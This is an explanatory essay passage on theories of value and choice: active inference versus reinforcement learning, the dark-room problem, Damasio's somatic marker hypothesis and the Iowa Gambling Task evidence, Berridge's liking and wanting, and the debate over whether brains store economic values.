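An agent that maximized reward over many licks could also prefer the new spout, because finding a reliable one would get it more water later. On the last lick before somebody takes both spouts away, what the agent learns can't get it any more water. The reward maximizer is then indifferent, but the new spout still scores 0.69 better on expected free energy.

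Looking at a place with no visible features can provide valuable information. In another simulation by Friston and colleagues, an agent looked around a picture that might show an upright, an upside-down or a rotated face. Most of its eye movements went to the eyes and nose, but one went to the forehead, which has no edges and so tells a viewer little about an upright face. The nose would have been there if the face were upside-down, and the left eye if it were rotated, so looking there tested both rival hypotheses.

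### Rewriting a reward as a prior

Any reward function can become a prior over outcomes. The rule is to make the probability of each outcome proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(o) ∝ exp(r(o)/τ)

The temperature, τ (tau), sets how sharply the prior favours high rewards. If water has a reward of 1 and no water a reward of 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and a temperature of 0.46 gives roughly the 0.9 and 0.1 used above. The logarithm of the prior is the original reward divided by τ and shifted by a constant, so among plans of equal length, the one that best satisfies the prior also has the highest expected total reward. Conversely, the logarithm of any prior can be used as a reward.

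So as far as preferences go, active inference and reinforcement learning can describe the same agent. The remaining differences are the information part of G and the account of where the priors come from.

Reinforcement learning agents often explore by acting partly at random, or because their designers add curiosity rewards. In active inference, exploration and preference come from one formula and are both measured in nats. Multiplying all rewards by ten does not change the best policy of an ordinary reinforcement learner, but it makes an active inference agent less curious, because each outcome counts for more nats while information counts for the same number as before. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, accept that choosing the temperature is the same as choosing the weight of an exploration bonus, so the designer still has to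 set that weight, through the temperature.

Friston and colleagues propose that preferences come from a hierarchy of processes, in which slower processes adjust the priors that faster ones use. Natural selection is the slowest and works like statistical model selection. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark suggest that animals are born with some predictions about their bodies, and that people acquire others through habit or from parents and peers. Drive theorists give a similar list of origins for setpoints, and the two accounts have similar gaps.

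De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, claims that active inference has a further advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning. An ordinary reinforcement learner has no principled way to resolve doubts about whether its reward function is correct, because the reward is outside its process of inference. But an active inference agent has this advantage only if it can learn its prior, not if the prior is fixed.

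Ovalle and Lucas (2020), in *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control*, built an agent that does this. They note that otherwise much of the effort of designing rewards moves to designing preferences. Their agent played Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to keep flapping to stay in the air and pass between pipes. Instead of points, the agent received a signal that was 1 while it was in the game and 0 when it was not, and it kept a running estimate of how often the signal was 1.

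Before it had any skill, the bird lasted about 19 to 62 steps, so it observed far more 1s than 0s. If it had seen 1 on 95 percent of recent steps, another 1 would have a surprise of 0.05 and a 0 would have a surprise of 3. The agent therefore learned to fly in ways that kept the signal at 1, which made a 0 rarer and even more surprising. In this limited sense it came to prefer survival, although nobody had labelled survival as good. But Ovalle and Lucas chose which signal it should monitor, and they acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to decide what an artificial agent's "internal" signals should be. The method also depends on the agent's early observations being mostly of good outcomes, because an agent that kept observing something harmful would learn to prefer that.

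### The dark room

If agents avoid surprise, why don't they find a dark, silent room and stay there? In 2012, Thornton, Friston and Clark discussed this "dark-room problem," which critics kept raising. Sun and Firestone revived it in *The Dark Room Problem*, arguing that an agent could "hack" the aim of minimizing prediction errors by going somewhere highly predictable.

*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the standard reply that surprise depends on the agent's model. Natural selection may have given animals a model in which dehydration and low blood sugar are improbable. A mouse that sat in a dark room without water would soon be making very surprising observations, even if nothing happened in the room. This answers the simple version of the objection, but the answer depends entirely on the agent's priors, because an agent with priors for darkness and starvation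 would stay in the room until it died.

The reply also doesn't explain why a mouse would leave a dark room with plenty of food and water. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues appeal to the information part of expected free energy. Exploring causes more prediction errors now but fewer later, so an agent that minimizes surprise over the long run has to be curious. Sun and Firestone had already objected that people ride roller coasters and read poetry, which don't obviously help them predict anything useful. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain such cases in detail.

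The mouse's curiosity also fades once it knows its surroundings thoroughly, because little information is left to gain. Friston and colleagues conclude at one point that an agent's prior beliefs about the future are simply those that minimize its uncertainty. An agent with only these priors would have no reason to leave a dark room that it knew completely, so the theory must also include preferences about the body.

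### Beliefs that behave like desires

People normally give up a belief when evidence contradicts it, but when the world doesn't match what they want, they try to change the world. By this test, a thirsty mouse's "belief" that it is hydrated looks like a desire.

Defenders of active inference accept much of the description. According to *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, the agent's model has to be biased towards favourable observations and need not be an accurate picture of the world. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues write of "optimistic predictions" and define an outcome's utility as the log of the agent's prior preference for it. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone summarize this reply as the claim that agents predict full bellies and adequate hydration, then act to make the predictions true. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing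 Mind*, which defends the wider theory, rejects this use of "optimism" as a label for wishful thinking, because an agent that sought out dark rooms would do so just as "optimistically".

Van de Cruys and colleagues explain why such predictions survive contrary evidence. They describe goals as predictions with high precision, meaning the brain gives them a lot of weight when they conflict with what it senses. This account may be right, but a prediction that resists evidence and makes an animal act is very close to what most people mean by a desire.

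A prisoner ten years into her sentence is almost certain that she will wake up in her cell tomorrow, and she would much rather not. If a single set of probabilities represented both what she expects and what she values, the cell would count as the best place she could be. Expected free energy avoids this by using separate probabilities for what each plan will lead to and for what the agent prefers. But the second set of probabilities is effectively the agent's preferences. The objection therefore refutes the claim that the theory does without desires, but it doesn't affect the mathematics, including the common unit for goals and information.

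Klein argues that the choice of the word "belief" matters even if the theory predicts the right behaviour, by analogy with theories of syntax. Several grammars might generate exactly the same sentences, but most of them would still be wrong about how people produce those sentences. To justify the word "belief", researchers would have to find that the brain represents its goals in the same way as its ordinary predictions, and an agent's choices alone cannot establish that.

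### Could any behaviour count against it?

The theory can explain why a mouse drinks by saying that its model predicted hydration, and why a mouse refuses water and dies by saying that its model predicted that instead. Friston and colleagues cite a theorem that any admissible decision rule, roughly one that no alternative beats in every situation, is optimal for at least one combination of prior beliefs and loss function. Several combinations may fit the same choices, so behaviour alone cannot identify an agent's priors. Sims treats the dark-room problem as several related worries, including whether the theory has any empirical content.

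Seth and colleagues reply that the general principle is a framework, not meant to be tested by itself, and that researchers should judge it by the specific models it leads to, such as models of where people look next. That is reasonable, and reinforcement learning is similar, since a modeller who may choose any reward function can also fit most behaviour. But the success of an eye-movement model then gives only indirect support to the claim that value is evidence. In a sharper test, experimenters would fix the priors before seeing an animal's choices, for example from the range of hydration it normally maintains. They could then check whether the animal still seeks information on the last lick, when it can no longer use that information.

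### Against reinforcement learning agents

A reviewer of Friston and colleagues' 2012 paper asked whether an agent could learn the required model in a practical way, since the car in the paper started out with one. For years the answer was unclear. *Distributional Active Inference* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2026) states that active inference has so far brought no major practical gains to the best reinforcement learning systems, and that attempts to apply it have mostly rediscovered familiar exploration methods.

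The system built by Akgül and colleagues had the best average rank on each of three sets of simulated control tasks, 19 tasks in all. On seven tasks with soft robots, for example, its average rank for final performance was 1.6 out of four, against 2.0 for the same system without the active inference component. It took about 12 percent more computing time. But the system never calculates expected free energy and has no separate term for information, as they point out, so its success is weak evidence for the theory described here.

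*AXIOM* (2025) presents an agent that learns simple video games within 10,000 steps. It matched or beat two strong reinforcement learning systems, BBF and DreamerV3, in all ten games. Its developers designed the games themselves and built into the agent the assumption that the world consists of objects that move smoothly and occasionally collide. That assumption suits these games well and may account for much of the advantage. They had not tried the agent on complicated control tasks.

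Nuijten and de Vries ran the most informative comparison, because they also tested their agent with only the information terms removed. The agent started with no knowledge of how its surroundings worked and had ten episodes to learn each of four tasks. All four tasks had sparse rewards, which stay constant until the agent gets near the goal. The main baseline was PETS, a reinforcement learning agent that also learns a model and plans with it. In this comparison, PETS had an exploration bonus tuned separately for each task. The table gives the percentage of time each agent spent at the goal in the tenth episode, averaged over ten runs.

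| Task | Active inference | Without information terms | PETS with tuned bonus | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing a pendulum upright | 75 | 0 | 27 | 3 |
| Mountain car | 38 | 0 | 33 | 32 |
| Swing a two-part arm above a line | 21 | 0 | 13 | 3 |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 89 | 89 | 42 | 5 |

Without the information terms, the agent did worse than random on three tasks. The goal was too far ahead for it to foresee, so every plan looked equally good and it stayed near its starting point. With the two-part arm, it visited 0.2 percent of the possible states, compared with 17 percent for the full agent. With the pole on the cart, it found the goal without looking for it, because even random movements often swung the pole upright.

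The results have limits. On the mountain car, Friston's own example, the full agent barely beat random actions, partly because a car in this version can stop in the goal region and stay there. PETS used much smaller neural networks than in its published form, to match the size of the new agent's networks. In a variant of the cart task with walls close to the cart, every method failed. One temperature worked for all four tasks, but Nuijten and de Vries expect that larger problems will need a different one.

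Still, removing the information terms made a very large difference, which is good evidence that seeking information helps an agent when rewards are rare. The result has little bearing on whether value is evidence, because Nuijten and de Vries made the priors in these experiments by converting ordinary reward functions with the exponential rule, and gave them to the agent at the start.

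## Bodily feelings as guides to choice

An agent could follow a drive formula, or act to fulfil a prior, without feeling anything. Yet people often say that they chose something because it felt right, and the neurologist Antonio Damasio thinks they are describing a real mechanism. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, past outcomes change how the body reacts to an option, and those reactions steer later choices. ("Somatic" means "of the body".)

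### How a marker forms

In *Two Myths about Somatic Markers*, Linquist and Bartol describe a girl who chases a ball into the road. Her mother scolds her, and her body reacts, perhaps with a pounding heart and a tight stomach. Her brain links that reaction to the road, the ball and whatever else she had in mind. The next time she sees a ball roll towards a road, some of the reaction returns. It works as an alarm that makes her less inclined to run. A good outcome can leave a positive marker, which makes an option more attractive.

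Damasio proposes that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region above the eye sockets, links situations to bodily states. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) describes two ways a marker can then operate. In the "body loop", the brain makes the body react and senses the reaction. In the "as-if loop", the brain activates its own representation of the reaction without making the body react, which is quicker.

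Markers are meant to save effort as well as prevent mistakes, because a person reasons fully only about the options that the markers flag as promising. Someone who plans four steps ahead with ten options at each step has 10,000 sequences to compare. If markers rule out seven of the ten options at each step, 81 sequences remain.

A somatic marker can involve three things that people might mean by "felt", but it requires only one of them.

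| What "felt" might mean | Example | Does a marker require it? |
|---|---|---|
| The body changes | The palms sweat | No, the brain can simulate the change |
| The brain represents a bodily change | Activity in regions that map the body | Yes |
| The person has a conscious feeling | A sense of dread | No, a marker can work unnoticed |

So somatic markers might still guide the choices of a person with dry palms and no sense of dread. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, and it is also vague. Linquist and Bartol find that Damasio and his colleagues are inconsistent about whether markers are necessary for decisions or merely helpful, whether they improve speed or accuracy, and which stage of a decision they affect. Combining the possible answers gives at least 38 hypotheses.

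### Elliot

Damasio developed the idea to explain the case of a patient he calls Elliot, who had a family and a successful career in accounting. When Elliot was 35, surgeons treating a brain tumour removed his ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides. He became disorganized and lost his job. He then lost his savings in an unwise business partnership, and his marriage ended. Yet his intelligence, memory and knowledge of social situations tested as normal or better, and in conversation he understood business and finance well.

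Damasio was struck by how little Elliot seemed to feel. Other patients with similar damage also reacted abnormally to emotional material, though not to neutral material. Damasio concluded that the loss of emotion had caused the bad decisions.

In 1985, Damasio and Paul Eslinger had raised another possibility, that Elliot might have reasoned well once he started but often failed to start. A laboratory problem is presented in words, with all the relevant facts together, whereas in life the facts arrive at different times and a person has to notice that there is a decision to make. Linquist and Bartol think that Damasio gave up this explanation too early. On their reading of the patient evidence, markers are more likely to alert people to a decision, or to move them to carry one out, than to help them compare the options.

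### Four decks of cards

Damasio's group at the University of Iowa wanted a laboratory test that patients like Elliot would fail. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins something, and some also carry a loss. The player does not know how long the game will last or which decks are best. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists the original cards in order, so readers can work out what a player would see in each deck.

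| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in the first ten cards | Total after eight cards | Total after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, of $150 to $350 | +$150 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | +$800 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of $50 | +$250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | +$400 | +$250 |

Decks A and B are the bad ones, losing an average of $25 a card, while C and D gain the same amount. But for the first eight cards B looks far better than the other decks, and this became important later.

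Dunn and colleagues recount that in the first study, 44 healthy volunteers gradually moved to decks C and D, while six patients with damage that included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex went on preferring A and B. Elliot took the test several times and never improved. The Iowa group described the patients as having "myopia for the future", meaning they took the immediate $100 and ignored the later loss. Maia and McClelland (2004) point out in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* that this description is flawed because each win and any loss come on the same card, so even a player who cared only about the next card should avoid the bad decks.

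### Sweating before knowing

The evidence that made the hypothesis famous was a measure of how well players' skin conducted electricity. Sweat increases conductance, and even a slight emotional reaction can produce a measurable rise. Both healthy players and patients showed such responses after they won or lost. As the game went on, healthy players, but not patients, also began to respond in the few seconds before they chose, and more strongly when they were about to choose a bad deck.

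In 1997 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues tested whether these anticipatory responses came before knowledge. Ten healthy people and six patients played the game, and the researchers stopped it at intervals to ask what they thought was going on. On average, the healthy players had a hunch about the decks by about the 50th card and a clear understanding by about the 80th. But before they had a hunch, they had apparently already begun to choose good decks and to sweat more when about to choose bad ones. Three of the healthy players never reached a clear understanding but still played normally, while three of the patients did reach one but still played badly.

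Maia and McClelland suspected that the questions were too vague. A player asked to say everything she knows about a game may leave out anything she is not sure of. They gave 20 students the original questions and another 20 a detailed questionnaire, first after 20 cards and then after every ten. It asked the students to rate each deck and to estimate how much it paid, how many cards in ten carried a loss and how big the average loss was. A student who had understood deck B perfectly would give answers that implied an average of

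100 − (1/10) × 1,250 = −25

dollars a card. They also judged each choice by what the student had seen so far, because it isn't a mistake to choose deck B when it has only ever paid out.

From the first set of questions onwards, most of the students could identify a deck that had done well for them. Those who chose well could nearly always give figures that justified the choice. The students showed that they knew the best strategy more reliably than they followed it. Maia and McClelland acknowledge that this doesn't prove the knowledge guided the choices, but it does mean that the choices can be explained without an unconscious signal.

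They had not measured skin responses, so sweating might still have come before knowledge. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured both in 32 people. Most participants knew enough to choose well after about 40 cards, and before then their anticipatory responses did not differ between good and bad decks. Fernie and Tunney also note that the 1997 experiment never found a statistically significant difference in anticipatory responses. *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology*, a recent review, still presents that experiment as some of the strongest evidence for the hypothesis.

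### What the patients could not do

In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that their hypothesis had always been about whether an emotional signal was present, not whether people had conscious knowledge. The main evidence for it came from patients whose intelligence was largely intact but whose emotional reactions were impaired. The card game was only further support, though it had shown that some of these patients knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. Bechara and colleagues also asked why those patients did not produce skin responses before choosing, if knowledge causes the responses.

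This is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but it gives up the most striking part of the 1997 result. Maia and McClelland had already given a possible answer to the question about the patients. If brain damage stopped a patient's knowledge from affecting either her actions or her sweat glands, she would choose badly and fail to sweat, but the failure to sweat would not cause the bad choices.

The order of the cards suggests a more specific explanation. Deck B starts well, so a player learns to like it and then has to change her mind. Patients with this kind of damage find such reversals difficult even in very simple tasks. In one task, they earned points by touching one pattern and leaving another alone. When the rule changed, they could report the change but kept responding as before. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah then reordered the Iowa decks so that the bad ones no longer looked good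 at the start, and patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people.

That is a serious problem for the original hypothesis, which predicts that patients who lack markers will do badly whatever the order of the cards. Bechara and colleagues had argued that reversing a choice needs a "stop" signal, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. Maia and McClelland (2005) replied that the region connects directly to the striatum, and that damage to the connected parts of the striatum also impairs reversal. The signal could therefore reach the brain's systems for choosing actions without going through the body.

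Difficulty with reversals may not fully explain poor performance on the game, however. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (Wright and Rakow, 2023) describes an experiment in which people with schizophrenia performed normally on the standard game. When the good decks later changed, the patients with the most severe negative symptoms did little better than chance. So some people who are poor at reversals can still learn the original task.

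### Choosing without feedback from the body

A more direct test is to study people whose bodily reactions are severely reduced. In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that control sweating, heart rate and similar functions degenerate, so the brain gets little or no feedback from these reactions. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (Rolls, 2025) reports that patients with this condition did as well as anyone else on the Iowa task and recognized emotions in faces normally.

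This is good evidence that people can make such choices without the body loop, or at least without the part of it that involves sweat glands and the heart. Damasio could reply that feedback from muscles matters more, or that the as-if loop, in which the brain simulates the body's response, takes over. The disease usually begins in middle age, so the brain has had decades to learn what the body would have done. But if a simulation is enough, sweat measurements are weak evidence of whether a marker is present, and the hypothesis becomes a claim about the brain's maps of the body.

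If that claim is right, people with damage to the somatosensory cortex, which maps the body, should have trouble with emotion. Rolls cites a study in which patients with more damage there reported greater changes in their emotions. But he points out that the damage often extended into the insula, next to the orbitofrontal cortex, where he thinks the brain works out how rewarding things are. The emotional changes might instead have come from damage to the orbitofrontal cortex's connections.

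Rolls also argues that once the brain has worked out that an option is bad, it would be "very inefficient and noisy" to make the body react, measure the reaction and base the choice on the measurement. He adds that the body's reactions are too coarse, since they can roughly separate fear from anger but not much more. Neither argument is decisive, because evolution has produced plenty of inefficient arrangements, and a marker that only has to warn does not need to separate fear from anger. Rolls agrees with Damasio that emotion can settle a choice when reasoning fails to, and doubts only that the signal goes through the body.

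### Do skin responses predict choices?

*Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 20 studies of healthy people playing the Iowa task, with 1,364 participants. In the 15 studies that could be combined, people with stronger anticipatory responses tended to play better, with a correlation of 0.22. Eight studies compared responses before good and bad decks, and that effect was only 0.10. Squaring these figures shows that the responses account for about 5 percent and 1 percent of the variation. Both estimates may be too high, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

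The meaning of the sweat responses is also unclear. In the original game, the bad decks have the biggest wins and losses, so sweating might reflect the size of the stakes. Researchers tested this in 2002 by giving the good decks the bigger wins and losses. Players then sweated more before choosing good decks, and still chose them. The Iowa group suggested that these responses were positive markers. But if a bigger response can mean either "avoid this" or "take this", something else must determine which it means, and no one had measured what that was.

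Other tasks have given the hypothesis less support. Wright and Rakow had people choose repeatedly between two "money machines". One paid out half the time, and the other paid out 70 percent of the time for the first 40 choices and 30 percent after that. In a longer version, the second machine's odds changed twice. Each version had 36 players, who learned which machine was better and adjusted, though less well, when the odds changed. Their anticipatory skin responses did not reliably predict good choices in either version. *An influential theory about emotion and decision-making just failed a new test* (Jarrett, 2017) describes earlier experiments by the same pair, in which people pumped up a balloon on a screen for points and lost them if it burst. People sweated more after a burst, but the amount they sweated did not predict whether they would pump again.

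Even the first step of the hypothesis, in which a bad outcome produces a distinctive bodily reaction, does not always occur. Losses produced larger responses than wins in only one of Wright and Rakow's two money-machine studies. In *Multiple timescales of temporal context in risky choice*, the average responses to wins, losses and safe outcomes were almost identical. Perhaps the stakes in these games are too low to produce strong bodily reactions. If so, both these games and the Iowa task are poor tests of the hypothesis.

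*The linkage between decision-making and bodily states* (Miranda, Duschek and Mata, 2025) measured a different bodily response, how hard 42 psychology students blinked at a sudden loud noise. This reflex is stronger when people are in a bad mood. Students who had done better on the Iowa task blinked more weakly, with correlations between −0.31 and −0.39. The researchers suggest that a good mood helps people use their intuitions. However, all the students did the task first, with their winnings on the screen throughout, so some of those who did badly may have been in a bad mood because they had just lost.

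Healthy players are not especially good at the task. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens, 2025) cites a review in which 13 of 17 studies found that people chose deck B as often as deck D. Losses are rare in both decks, which seems to matter more to players than the overall total. If a bodily marker is supposed to warn people off a deck like B, with its occasional enormous losses, it often fails to.

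### Liking and wanting

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who co-authored the Dead Sea salt experiment, has long argued that pleasure and motivation are separate processes, which he calls "liking" and "wanting". If so, pleasure may not be the feeling that makes something valuable, even though it seems a more promising candidate than sweat. Berridge measures liking in rats by filming their faces, because they lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. He measures wanting by whether they approach a reward and how hard they work for it.

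Wanting a reward and liking it can occur separately. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the striatum of some rats. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. Yet the rats still licked their lips, a sign of enjoyment, as much as before when researchers put sugar solution into their mouths. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste that came before illness. Mice with a mutation that leaves them with extra dopamine work harder for sweet food but don't show more signs of enjoying it. Opioid drugs do increase lip-licking if researchers inject them into one small part of the nucleus accumbens.

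So newspapers were wrong to call dopamine the brain's pleasure chemical. The result is compatible with dopamine signalling prediction errors, since a fully expected treat produces no such error but presumably still tastes good. Berridge thinks that dopamine makes rewards and their cues attractive, which would explain why the salt-depleted rats rushed to a lever for something they had never enjoyed. Liking and wanting usually rise and fall together in normal animals, so showing that they are different takes an intervention like this one.

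If "value" means whatever gets an animal to act, it need not be felt, because an animal can act without any increase in pleasure. It can also enjoy something without making any effort to get it. Even "liking" in Berridge's sense need not be conscious. He puts the word in quotation marks because it refers to a reaction, and rats with no working connection between the forebrain and the brainstem still show the same facial reactions.

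### A source of value or a reading of it?

Even if somatic markers influence choices, it doesn't follow that value comes from them. A marker forms after an outcome that was already good or bad for the person. Losing $1,250 in play money doesn't harm anyone's body, so a player who sweats after losing it must first have understood that it was a loss. Rolls raises the same difficulty for every theory that derives emotion from bodily reactions, because none explains why some events make us run and others don't.

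Physical harm is different because a bodily state can be part of the outcome, and so a source of value. If spoiled food makes someone sick, the nausea may itself be what is bad about the outcome, just as dehydration is in a drive theory. Damasio's later proposal with Kingson Man for vulnerable robots relies on bodily states having this role. But a queasy feeling at the sight of the same food a week later is a prediction, and any value it carries comes from the earlier illness.

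A prediction of this kind plays the same role as a value function, and an agent can learn one without a body. Suppose a player starts with an estimate of 0 for deck B and corrects it by a fifth of the error after each card. After eight wins of $100, the estimate is about $83. The ninth card wins $100 but loses $1,250, a net loss of $1,150. The error is about −$1,233, so the estimate falls to about −$163 and the player switches to another deck. Latibeaudiere and colleagues describe several models that learn from errors in a similar way, and a simpler one in which players stay with a deck after a win and leave it after a loss. The simpler model fitted people's choices better than one of the best-known learning models. None of these models has a term for the body, so the choices alone give no reason to think that the brain stores the estimate as a bodily reaction, although it might.

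A marker that only copies an estimate could still matter if the person's choice depends on the copy. Researchers can test this by changing the body while leaving the estimate alone. Rolls cites an experiment in which people received adrenaline and then sat with an actor who either insulted them or fooled around. The drug could make an emotion stronger, but the situation determined which emotion it was. That fits a more modest role for bodily feedback, as an amplifier. Damasio has made similar suggestions. He wrote that markers boost attention and working memory and, according to Rolls, told a conference in 2000 that they merely give the system a jolt. A jolt might make someone take a decision seriously, but it can't guide her choice of deck.

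### Emotions as a value function

In *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview from November 2025, Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, described a patient he had once read about who felt no emotions after a stroke or an accident. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. The case resembles Elliot's, though Sutskever did not name the patient and Elliot's damage came from a tumour and surgery. Patel then asked what the machine-learning equivalent of emotion would be. Sutskever answered that emotion "should be some kind of a value function thing", but he doubted that any existing system offered a very good analogy.

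Sutskever's reasoning starts from how developers were training AI models to solve long problems. In the simplest method, the model works through thousands of steps, receives a score at the end, and learns nothing until then. With a value function it could learn sooner, as a chess player who loses a piece does not have to finish the game to know that something went wrong. Sutskever suggested that human emotions influence our value function in a way that evolution has built in. He thought that because emotions are simple, they remain useful in a world very different from the one they evolved in, though hunger is a poor guide where food is plentiful.

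The skin responses fit this comparison surprisingly well. Patients with ventromedial damage responded to wins and losses but not in anticipation of them, as if they had kept the reward signal but lost the estimate that predicts it. Latibeaudiere and colleagues note that patients with amygdala damage had no skin responses even to the wins and losses. This looks more like losing the reward signal.

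Other evidence fits less well. Sutskever said that anything an agent can do with a value function it can also do without one, only more slowly. But Elliot took the card game repeatedly and did not learn it at all. The patients who played the shuffled game normally must have been able to form estimates of some kind. Their trouble came when a deck they had learned to prefer turned bad, and some kept choosing it even though they could say it had turned bad. In reinforcement learning terms, that looks more like a policy that has stopped following its value function than like a missing value function.

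The patients show that a person can know which option is better and still not take it, and that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex helps to prevent this. They don't show that a lack of feeling causes the bad choices. The damaged tissue has several functions, so losing it could cause both a loss of emotion and a failure to change course without one causing the other. Emotion also may not always improve decisions, since Bechara and colleagues mention tasks in which such patients choose better than healthy people.

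The evidence from these patients applies even less directly to artificial agents. Elliot's brain had developed with the part he later lost, so his difficulties provide little evidence about a system that never had it. Sutskever said only that a model may or may not be able to learn the equivalent of emotion from its training text. A chess program already estimates how well it is doing and uses that estimate to choose its next move, without having a body.

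## Whether an agent has to store values at all

A chess program can learn which move to make in a given kind of position without estimating how well it is doing. Neuroeconomists, who study how brains make economic choices, have mostly assumed that people and animals choose by comparing estimates of value, but some in the field now argue that brains often choose without such estimates.

### A common currency

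On the standard view, the brain gives each option a numerical value on a single scale and picks the option with the highest value. This scale is the "common currency" that DeWeese invoked in defence of reward. An option's value should not depend on the alternatives. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a diner for whom steak should have the same value whether the other dish is salmon or lobster.

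Camillo Padoa-Schioppa, working with John Assad at Harvard, recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys that were choosing between juices. Some neurons responded to an offer according to how much the monkey valued it, regardless of which side it was on or what the alternative was.

*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* describes three groups of cells in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex. Offer value cells respond to how good one of the offers is, chosen value cells to how good the chosen offer is, and chosen juice cells to which juice the monkey picked. The region seems to contain both the inputs to a comparison and its results. A weak electric current there disrupted the monkeys' comparisons without changing how much each offer was worth to them, so the region apparently contributes to the choice rather than only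 registering it.

In "The Valuationist Model of Human Agent Architecture" (2025), the philosopher Sripada defends a broad version of the standard view, arguing that people are reinforcement learning agents. Sripada's slides for *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* cite models of this kind for monetary, social and moral choices, for attention and for self-control. In these models, an agent typically improves its actions by learning to predict how much reward each will bring. Sripada concludes that an agent isn't truly responsible for choosing cheese over grapes if its reward function favours cheese, its predictions are accurate and it makes no mistakes, because it cannot choose the grapes. But this argument depends more on the reward function than on stored values, because an agent that had learned "go for the cheese" directly from the same rewards would be in the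 same position.

### The same recordings without values

Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that a brain may be able to work out what something is worth when it has to, but they doubt that it usually does. Someone choosing between an orange and a car needs no common scale, because the orange is for thirst and the car is for getting somewhere. If two options are very similar, she can choose at random or repeat her last choice. The mice in the two-spout experiment usually repeated their last choice when their hunger and thirst were nearly balanced. When people can look up the features of several options, they tend to compare them one feature at a time instead of working out a total value for each.

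Hayden and Niv reject value in the sense of a single item's worth on a scale that covers all goods, with meaningful distances between the numbers. They don't mean expected return. They accept that economists can describe people as if they compared such numbers, just as one can describe a billiards player as if she had worked out the geometry of her shots.

Hayden and Niv's case against the neural evidence starts with a 1999 experiment. Orbitofrontal neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv interpret this as a signal of preference, which is the result of a comparison and not an input to it.

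*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* supports a different explanation, in which offer value cells adjust to the range of values available. Suppose a cell fires 20 times a second for the best available offer. An offer worth 2 will then produce 10 spikes a second if the best is worth 4, but only 4 spikes a second if the best is worth 10. Within each range, firing rises linearly with value, so the cell carries more information than "better" or "worse". Changing the range did not change the animals' preferences, so some later stage must correct for it. This adaptation explains the 1999 result well, but it means that nobody can read an offer's value from such a cell without knowing the range.

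Hayden and Niv also suggest that a neuron might signal which option is on offer rather than how good it is. In an experiment with three juices, such a neuron could respond to each juice with an arbitrary strength, and its responses could rank the juices in six orders. One order would match the monkey's preferences and one would reverse them, so a third of such neurons would seem to track value by chance. Real recordings include neurons whose responses rise with value and neurons whose responses fall with it, and most neurons show no relationship with value.

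Hayden and Niv propose a test in which a monkey sees two pictures together for the first time, each signalling 0.1 millilitres of juice. If its neurons encode value, they should respond as they do to a single picture that signals 0.2 millilitres. When Hayden and Niv published in 2021, they knew of nobody who had tried this. Even if the responses matched, the neurons might only be adding up amounts of juice. A mixture of juice and food would be a stricter test, because adding those together requires a common currency.

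### Learning what to do

In Hayden and Niv's alternative, the brain learns a policy directly. An action that turns out better than expected becomes more likely, and one that turns out worse becomes less likely. In their example, four actions lead to 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An agent that learns this way may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0 for the four actions. It always takes the third, which is as good as any, but the strengths don't show that the fourth is equally good or that the second is better than the first.

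A policy that stays partly random can preserve more. Consider an agent that maximizes its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Its best policy, which theorists call "soft-optimal", gives each action a in state s the probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, the sum runs over all the available actions b, and the temperature τ sets the size of the bonus. Taking logarithms gives

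τ ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the value of the state, including the bonus. The policy depends only on how each action compares with the state as a whole. If every action becomes 20 units worse, so does the state, and the policy stays the same. The table shows this for a mouse in two cages, with τ set to 1.

| | Value of going for water | Value of going for food | Value of the state | Chance of choosing water |
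|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable cage | 12 | 11 | 12.3 | 73% |
| Flooded cage | −8 | −9 | −7.7 | 73% |

Someone who knew the mouse's policy in each cage could calculate that water is worth ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1 unit, more than food in both cages, but not which cage was flooded.

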